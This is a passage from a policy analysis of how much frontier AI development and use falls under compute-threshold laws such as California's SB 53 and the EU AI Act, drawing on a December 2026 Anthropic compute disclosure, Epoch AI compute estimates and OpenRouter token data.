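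Epoch AI's own projection is roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Growth at a constant rate between those two figures would give 56 models at the end of 2028 if "by" means the end of the year, or 106 if it means the start. Both numbers are well within Kumar and Manning's interval.

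The number of models since then has not clearly matched the forecasts. If the largest run of the following year used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives about ten new models above 10^26. But the May 2026 list of three models adds only Grok 4 to the two that Kumar and Manning had counted 13 months earlier. Companies may have trained more such models without giving outsiders enough information to identify them. They may also have found ways to build better models with less compute, and there is now direct evidence that one company has done so.

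### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In the article that accompanied the company's loss curve, Kaplan added that many took considerably less and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

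Kaplan's statement does not include a figure for each model or identify the models below the threshold. The totals include reinforcement learning, so the numbers are not low because of omitted later stages of training. In the discussion below backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are under 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.0 might be too. He thinks Opus 5.5 may be above it, like Mythos and Fable.

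Nesov had previously estimated that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain the Opus 4 models. He worked partly from prices, since what a company charges for each token, together with its likely profit margin, gives some idea of how large the model is. After the disclosure, he suggested different values that would fit it better:

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
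| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100 chips, or the equivalent | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Compute, from 6 × *N* × *D* | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.73 × 10^26 |

The revised figure is about a quarter of the earlier one. The hardware method gives almost the same ratio, because the revised estimate assumes half as many chips and an H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. No single change seems extreme, but together they lower the estimate from three times California's threshold to below it. Nesov chose the new values to fit what Anthropic had said, so they illustrate how an estimate can go wrong but do not independently confirm the disclosure.

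If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for other companies' models to the same extent, correcting the estimates by dividing them by four would remove about nine models a year from the number above a fixed threshold, according to the formula derived from Kumar and Manning's data. But Anthropic may be unusual. Its disclosure contains no information about how much compute OpenAI, Google or xAI used, so it would be a mistake to correct their figures by the same factor.

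### What follows under California's law

SB 53 defines frontier models and frontier developers separately, so the disclosure affects the status of Anthropic's models more than the company's. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, however capable it is, but Anthropic can still be a frontier developer because of another model.

The company is almost certainly a frontier developer. Kaplan said that "most" of the released models were below 10^26 FLOP, which implies that at least one was not. The definition of a frontier developer, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its website, also covers unfinished training runs and unreleased models. A company does not appear to lose the status by switching to smaller models, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

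The company-wide duties, such as having a frontier AI framework, therefore still apply to Anthropic. But the National Law Review notes that a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified *frontier model*, so Anthropic would not legally have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold. The summaries that large developers send to the state about the risks of internal use also concern only frontier models, so they would not have to cover such a model.

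| Case | Frontier model? | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's largest model ever took 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP | No | No |
| A company that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP releases one with 0.8 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| A company has begun a run that it intends to take to 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Not yet | Yes |
| A small firm fine-tunes another company's open-weight model, which took 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Probably | No |

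The small firm in the last row is not a frontier developer because the definition requires a developer to have used, or intend to use, enough compute itself, and modifying someone else's large model does not count.

For Anthropic, measured coverage depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose a company releases five models trained with 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP each and two trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP each. Only two of the seven (29%) are frontier models under SB 53, but they account for 63% of the compute, and all seven (100%) come from a frontier developer. All three figures are correct, but only the first two measure coverage by the duties that attach to particular models.

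#### Fine-tuning and reuse of earlier models

Developers often build a new version of a model by continuing to train an old one. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run plus the compute used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to the earlier model. The total accumulates from version to version.

Suppose a company uses 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 0.2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, then releases the result as version 1. Versions 2 and 3 each add 0.15 × 10^26 of further training, so the three totals are 0.8, 0.95 and 1.1 × 10^26. Version 3 is a frontier model, although no single stage used more than 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company then trains version 4 from scratch with 0.9 × 10^26, the count starts again, and version 4 is not a frontier model even if better algorithms have made it more capable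 than version 3.

Something like this may already have happened. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining older models, and he thinks it possible that Opus 5.0 used less compute than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's figures would match the legal definition only if each later version's total included all the compute used for the versions before it.

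*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. The smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but the developer has not modified the larger model, so SB 53 seems to count only the compute used to train the smaller model. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models explicitly, but the March 2026 amendments replaced this provision with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

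SB 53 also counts every integer or floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. If 25,000 H100 chips run for 85 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 0.73 × 10^26 operations in a 16-bit format. In an 8-bit format, the same chips could perform twice as many in the same time, which would put the model above the threshold. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, the two formats differ by a factor of 4.4, according to Nesov.

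### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

Two proposals for a federal law have made the choice of threshold a political dispute. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would use 10^26 FLOP, as the state laws do, while a bill drafted by Anthropic would use 10^25. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared its draft with a small number of congressional offices to show what its existing policy proposals might look like as legislation. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this explanation and strongly criticises the draft.

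David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. He wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He also argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect established companies from competition (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

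The disclosure contradicts Sacks's description of the frontier, at least for Anthropic. Some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold, rather than a hundred times. His figure may be right for a few of the largest models. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. But a threshold designed for only those models would leave out much of the frontier.

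The disclosure does not settle how much a lower threshold would burden start-ups, but "most of Silicon Valley" is a considerable exaggeration for now. At the prices Denain and Wu assumed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs between about $12 million and $56 million in computing alone. Most start-ups cannot afford that today, though well-funded ones can. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover about 15 more models a year worldwide. Some of these would come from companies that already have a larger model, so the number of newly regulated companies would be smaller.

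Sacks did say "eventually", though, and his case is stronger for the future. As chips improve, training with 10^25 FLOP will become cheaper and more companies will be able to afford it. A revenue test like California's would solve much of this problem without raising the compute threshold. It would miss a small company that built a dangerous model, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably would too.

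Supporters of a lower threshold argue that 10^26 FLOP now misses leading models, and the disclosure supports this. How much oversight this removes is less clear. Under California's SB 53, Anthropic remains a frontier developer either way, but the duties tied to particular models don't apply to those below the threshold. All but the smallest of these models probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The gap would be most serious for a company that had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, because it could reach the frontier without any duties under SB 53.

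Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it had recommended 10^25 FLOP for six months before it published the disclosure. But the change would also bring its own models under more rules, which makes it less likely that it wants to burden only its competitors. On the evidence so far, 10^25 is the better of the two thresholds for covering today's most capable models. It is unlikely to remain so for long, because the size of the largest training runs and the efficiency of training keep changing.

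### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The 10^26 FLOP threshold first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that neither threshold ever had a strong technical basis. It objects that a fixed number will cover too many harmless models as compute grows and miss risky ones as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but they also wanted regulators to update them over time and combine them with other measures.

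#### A moving threshold

A compute threshold may need to rise or fall over time, depending on what legislators want it to do. If they want to cover only a small group of leading models, it should rise as the largest training runs grow. If they want to keep covering models that can do a particular kind of harm, it should fall as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute.

If efficiency improved threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take only about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. If the largest training run grew fourfold each year, a threshold tied to it would rise by a factor of 64 over the same three years. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projects that better algorithms and hardware together will cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about a thousandfold in five years.

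backslashN argues that the disclosure undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that recent improvements have made training about three times more efficient, so reaching the level of Fable 5.0 would now take 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26. That would still require a large cluster, but a threshold meant to cover models at this level would have to fall by two-thirds.

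A threshold tied to the largest run is also hard to apply, because a company cannot work out whether it is covered if that depends on a competitor's secret. With a cut-off at a tenth of the largest run, Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP gives a threshold of 10^26, while Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 gives 3 × 10^25. An Opus model trained with 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered under Nesov's guess but not under Sacks's figure. A regulator would need to collect the compute figures confidentially and publish a threshold each year, before companies began the training runs it would apply to.

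#### Capability and spending tests

The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a definition based on capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop one and update it regularly. This would handle both distillation and efficient training, since the definition would depend on what the model can do. But under a pure capability test, a company could not know in advance that it must, for example, secure the model during training. The result would also depend on how well the testers bring out the model's abilities.

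Pretraining loss could give an earlier warning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that companies set themselves limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Legislators could in principle also use loss to trigger legal duties. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Because pretraining loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, it would be a doubtful replacement for compute in a law.

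Other proposals use the company's spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. At Denain and Wu's prices, $5 million buys at most about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that had spent $100 million could be covered even if its models were fairly small. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines measures of size, such as training compute above 10^26 FLOP and research spending above $500 million, with a separate capability requirement for the company's systems. A commission could adjust the compute figure. These combined criteria would be harder to get around than a single threshold, but outsiders would also find it harder to tell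 which companies are covered.

#### The EU's powers

The AI Act already combines a fixed threshold with ways to correct it. A company whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should not count as posing systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. It can also change the threshold through a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation, to account for better algorithms or hardware.

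On paper, this is the best available design, because compute gives companies a simple test they can apply before training, and officials can correct the result once they know more about the model. But the correction works only if officials use their powers. To designate an efficient model, the AI Office, which has a small evaluation unit, must first notice it and then gather enough evidence to justify the decision. A measure of coverage should therefore count a model below 10^25 FLOP as covered only once the Commission has designated it, even though the Commission could have done so earlier.

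#### California's annual review

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments removed that power and excluded models below the compute threshold. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature.

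In its first review, due by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must consider whether companies can determine their status before training, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but the errors in public estimates of Claude's training compute show that outsiders struggle to verify it. The department stopped accepting public comments in June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

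According to the Governor of California's summary, the state's separate expert recommendations from November would apply baseline standards to all AI companies, making the threshold less important. Even if the Department of Technology recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would remain outside the definition of a frontier model until the legislature amended the law.

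## How much development goes unreported

Outsiders can compare a model with a legal threshold only if they know the model exists. Companies under the EU's or California's rules have to disclose information about their models, but a company outside those rules can train one without telling anyone. Uncovered models are therefore more likely to be missing from the count, so estimates of the share of models covered tend to be too high when they are based on known models.

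Suppose outsiders know of 100 units of frontier development, 80 of them under a rule. They would put coverage at 80%. If there are another 60 units they have never heard of, none of them covered, the true figure is 80 out of 160, or 50%. In general, if *K* is known development, *U* is unknown development and *c* is the covered share of each,

$$\text{true coverage} = \frac{c_K K + c_U U}{K + U}$$

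The measured share, *c_K*, is too high if unknown development is less well covered than known development, which is likely but not certain. For example, public lists leave out Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models, but California's law covers the internal use of any that took more than 10^26 FLOP, so adding those models could raise the share.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Greenhouse gas statistics have the same problem. Governments compile methane inventories partly by multiplying the number of wells, pipelines and compressors by typical leak rates, and scientists can check the result by measuring the gas in the air. Alvarez and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, used measurements at facilities and from aircraft to estimate that the industry emitted about 13 million tonnes in 2015, about 60% more than the official inventory.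 They thought the inventory probably missed leaks from equipment that was not working normally. If no rule applied to the missing methane, a coverage share based on the inventory would be 1.6 times the true share, as in the example above.

For AI, the equivalent of an inventory is a list of known data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds them using news, permits and satellite images, in which rows of cooling units and backup generators are visible. The number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much heat a site can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. Dividing that power by what each chip and its supporting equipment need gives the number of chips. For example, if servers and other computing equipment add 74% to the chips' power, each one-kilowatt chip needs 1.74 kilowatts, so a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment can run about 57,000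 of them.

Epoch AI expresses the result in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. This measures capacity, not training compute. Epoch AI lists 99 sites. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites together held 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The list leaves out many sites below 100 megawatts and is less complete outside the United States. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but are hard to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

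The other method starts with the companies that design the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up estimated sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips account for most of the world's AI compute. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips took three months to install, or about 12 million if they took six.

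These two methods check each other less well than air measurements check a methane inventory. Epoch AI calculates the 46% by dividing the compute at known sites by its chip-based total, so the figure cannot confirm that total. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a building contains, it also infers them from its chip ownership data, which come from the sales estimates.

### Who uses the chips

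The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but they rent much of it to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five American developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

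| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. These estimates do not assign the other 9.9 million H100e to a frontier developer. This remainder comes from subtraction, so it includes the errors in all the other figures. In April 2026, for example, Epoch AI corrected its ownership data because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". The mistake had inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

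The remainder also includes all Chinese developers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate for China of 2.8 million H100e (90% interval 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide, but this includes compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The location of compute is therefore a poor guide to which country's developers have it. Lists of known sites are even less reliable for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

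### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives smugglers and their customers a strong reason to hide the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's.

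Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much computing power has been smuggled into China. The first starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of these, half of them in a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The assumed detection rate affects the result most. If 200,000 H100e were known to have arrived, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. Epoch AI considers that whole range possible, and its median for this method is about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000 H100e.

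An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's interval. This is only weak confirmation, because both estimates build on the same model of the grey market from the think tank CNAS. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much compute per dollar as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have reached China through Malaysia alone. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) traced diverted chips through six months of government records and believes that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

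Smuggling mainly changes who has the chips. It has little effect on the estimated world total, because the sales figures already include smuggled chips. But the median estimate of smuggled computing power is less than 7% of the unexplained 9.9 million H100e, and smaller than the error Epoch AI corrected in April.

### Stating coverage as a range

Calculating the covered share of *development* means leaving out the compute that companies use to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If the other four companies did the same, the five had about 3.1 million H100e for development. Suppose that all five are large frontier developers under California's SB 53, which took effect the day after these estimates end, and that all their development counts as covered. This is generous, since most experiments fall under no specific duty.

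In the middle row of the table, coverage ranges from 24% (3.1 out of 13.0 million H100e), if all of the unexplained compute is uncovered frontier development, to 100%, if none of it is frontier development. The other rows show how the result depends on how many of the chips sold were running.

| World compute running at the end of 2025 | Unexplained | Coverage if none of it is frontier development | If a fifth is | If all of it is |
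|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million H100e | 5.9 million | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| 16 million H100e | 9.9 million | 100% | 61% | 24% |
| 20 million H100e | 13.9 million | 100% | 52% | 18% |

True coverage must be below 100%, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot develop models close to the frontier and their compute is in the remainder. If a quarter of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate went into such work, coverage could be at most 81%. A stricter definition of coverage lowers the whole range. If final training runs of released models took about 10% of research compute at each of the five companies, roughly the share at OpenAI in 2024, a rule that applied only to those runs would cover between 2% and 10% of development.

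The lower end of the range is also unrealistic, because much of the remaining compute probably goes to uses other than frontier training. Google had about 4 million H100e running, but DeepMind probably used less than half. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and it uses other chips to select advertisements and videos. Meta used about half of its chips for similar purposes in mid-2025. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may take up to 5% of the world's compute, or 0.8 million H100e. Other likely uses include running open-weight models, training smaller language models, generating images and video, and research in biology and robotics.

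China's six leading AI companies would also struggle to pay for millions of chips for research, because they earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. State funding or a rich parent company could make up some of the difference.

But 1% of the remainder, or 99,000 H100e, would be enough to train an important model. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, together they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Nearly all development compute could therefore be covered while a model above the threshold remained unknown. The range is better evidence of how much of the industry's work is covered than of whether every dangerous model is covered.

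The range will also change as the leading companies grow. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years, which would shrink the unexplained share and raise the lower bound without any new law.

### Reports that would narrow the range

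Reports from the large cloud companies and chip owners would be the most useful. If the five companies that hold 71% of AI compute reported how much went to advertising, to their own AI research and to each large AI customer, outsiders could classify most of the remainder. If the reports showed that only a fifth of the remainder was frontier development, the lower bound would rise from 24% to 61%. Reports from AI developers would replace the assumption that each uses half its compute for research, but would reveal little about the other 9.9 million H100e.

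#### Compute allocation

The frontier AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois do not require companies to publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic has published its figures voluntarily. Dean and Larsen propose a more detailed log, in which each entry would record the type of work, the user, the model, the kind of chip and the hours used, so an auditor could check a published total against individual jobs. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a rule in October 2026 on disclosing how companies use AI to develop new models. Such a rule would show more about how much research is automated than about how much research is done in total.

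#### Training starts

The United States briefly had a broader reporting system. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the Biden administration would use that law to make AI developers disclose their safety tests to the government. Companies also had to report frontier training runs, large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

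Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Neither system will reveal developers that its law doesn't cover, so notices of training runs mainly improve the count of covered models.

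#### Data-centre registers

A register of data centres would also include sites used by developers outside binding oversight. A bill from US Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). This would add many of the American sites between 50 and 100 megawatts that Epoch AI tends to miss. To help measure oversight, the reports would also need to identify each site's main users, which Epoch AI often cannot determine.

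#### Secrecy and cost

Companies' main objection to such reports is that they could help competitors. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious for a detailed breakdown of experiments but much weaker for the totals needed to calculate a coverage share, and METR was able to publish its main conclusions. A regulator could likewise collect the details in confidence and publish only industry-wide totals for research, inference and other uses.

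Another proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would reveal even less about what chips are doing. An auditor would send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. But the test would show only whether a chip was in use, not whether it was training models or serving customers, which is the main uncertainty here.

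Cost is a weaker objection for large sites. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt, a 50-megawatt data centre costs around $1.5 billion to build and equip, so an annual report would be a trivial expense. Logging every job and auditing the logs would cost much more, especially for small cloud companies that do not already track what their customers run. Exempting those companies would be reasonable, but it would leave the use of their compute unreported.

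## How much of the use of AI is covered

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run finished models, and measures of training or research don't count that half. *Deployment coverage* is the share of AI use that involves models covered by a rule. It can differ a lot from training coverage, because a model trained with little compute may have far more users than one trained with much more.

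Suppose that, in the five-model example, A1 accounts for 30% of use, A2 for 40%, B1 for 5% and C1 for 25%. A3 is internal and has no customers. The rule on released models above 10^26 FLOP covers A1 and B1, which account for 35% of use but 83% of the compute behind released models. Most of the difference comes from A2, which is the most popular model but falls just below the threshold. A developer-based rule for companies A and B would cover 75% of use. The other 25% is use of C1, an open-weight model that took only 3% of the released models' compute.

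### Choosing a unit of use

The usage figures in the example could refer to users, requests, tokens, spending or inference compute. Suppose they refer to tokens, and that A1 and B1 cost $10 per million tokens, A2 costs $2 and C1 costs $0.50. Suppose also that A1 and B1 use four times as much compute per token as the other two.

| Unit | Released models above 10^26 FLOP | Everything at companies A and B |
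|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 35% | 75% |
| Inference compute | 68% | 88% |
| Spending | 79% | 97% |

Large models tend to be expensive, so a rule aimed at them covers a much larger share of spending than of tokens. The share of users covered would be harder to interpret than these measures, because many people use several models. Someone who asks A1 one question a month and C1 fifty a day would count as a user of a covered model even if only A1 is covered.

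For public safety, the best unit would be high-risk use, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Nobody can count these requests reliably, and they may be distributed very differently from ordinary ones. If 60% of them went to C1 because users can remove its safeguards, the developer-based rule would cover at most 40% of high-risk use, despite covering 75% of all tokens. "High-risk" can also mean decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The Center for Data Innovation points out that rules on discrimination and surveillance, including Colorado's law on automated decisions, depend on how people use a system, not on how a company built it. A measure that included these decisions would have to count those laws too.

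### What the public data show

#### Chatbots

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in July 2026, and OpenAI said it also had more than two million business customers, according to 赵's report *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Google's Gemini app has more than a billion *monthly* users. The two user counts are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month appears in a monthly count but usually not in a weekly one. OpenAI declined to give a monthly figure.

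The market research firm Comscore counts prompts instead of people. It estimated that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, notes that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or the margin of error.

None of these figures show which model answered. Since 9 October, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they had before, and consumers need a paid plan to use Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the billion users may therefore never use Google's largest models. If Flash-Lite took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, their use would fall outside California's duties for frontier models, as A2's does in the example.

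#### OpenRouter

The most detailed data on individual models come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through a single interface. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens over the year.

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% at the beginning of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. But closed models, whose parameters are not available to download, accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. These figures imply that a token from a closed model costs roughly ten times as much on average as one from an open-weight model.

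If every closed model came from a large frontier developer under California's law and no open-weight model did, the law would cover 22% of tokens on OpenRouter but nearly 75% of spending. A year earlier, it would have covered 69% of tokens, so token coverage would have fallen by two-thirds because customers changed models, without any change in the law. These assumptions are crude, since American companies also release open-weight models, but token coverage probably did fall.

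Chinese developers account for much of the open-weight traffic. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 53% of all tokens, while the other three were American and handled 9%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), published on the Chinese state news portal China.org.cn. One DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 65 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as the three American models combined. But in the software task on which customers spent the most, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the spending and the leading Chinese model about 10%.

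Counting tokens also exaggerates how much work *agents* do. These systems call a model repeatedly to complete a task, usually sending back the whole history at each step. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 40,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 420,000 in total. Providers store, or cache, the results of earlier processing, so repeated text takes much less compute than new text and costs customers about an eighth as much. In November, agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, 54% of its spending and only 21% of its requests.

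#### The rest of the market

OpenRouter is a small part of the market. It processes 250 trillion tokens a week, or about 36 trillion a day. Google's own developer interfaces process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo, or about 46 trillion a day. Both are far below the total for China, which exceeded 500 trillion a day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

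The Chinese figure needs some caution. Jiang (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* that the total in March was just over 140 trillion. Use could have more than tripled in three months, given how quickly agents have spread, but the two totals may also count different things.

If the June figure is roughly right, the share of AI use that is covered depends more on whether China's own rules count than on any detail of Western law. China, Google's interfaces and OpenRouter add up to about 580 trillion tokens a day. If China's rules on public AI services don't count, covering all the traffic at Google and OpenRouter would bring the share to only 14%. The true share without China's rules is likely to be higher, because the total omits ChatGPT and nearly all of Anthropic's business, for which no comparable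 figures appear to be public.

Data on models that people run on their own computers are even worse. A Chinese official said that Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). The figure is evidence of wide distribution, but it can't be turned into a share of use, because one download can serve a company's entire staff and automated systems can download the same model thousands of times without anyone using it.

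| Data | Direct business contracts | Use in China | Self-hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini user counts | Mostly left out | Mostly left out | Left out |
| Comscore's prompt shares | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Google's token count | Google's only | Probably very little | Left out |
| OpenRouter | Left out | Probably very little | Left out |
| China's token total | Those in China | Included | Unclear |
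| Downloads | Left out | Included | Copies, not use |

The most serious omission from OpenRouter's data, for estimating coverage, is probably direct contracts. Large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic have little need for a service like OpenRouter, so its data likely understate the share of use that runs on American closed models.

### When a model leaves its developer

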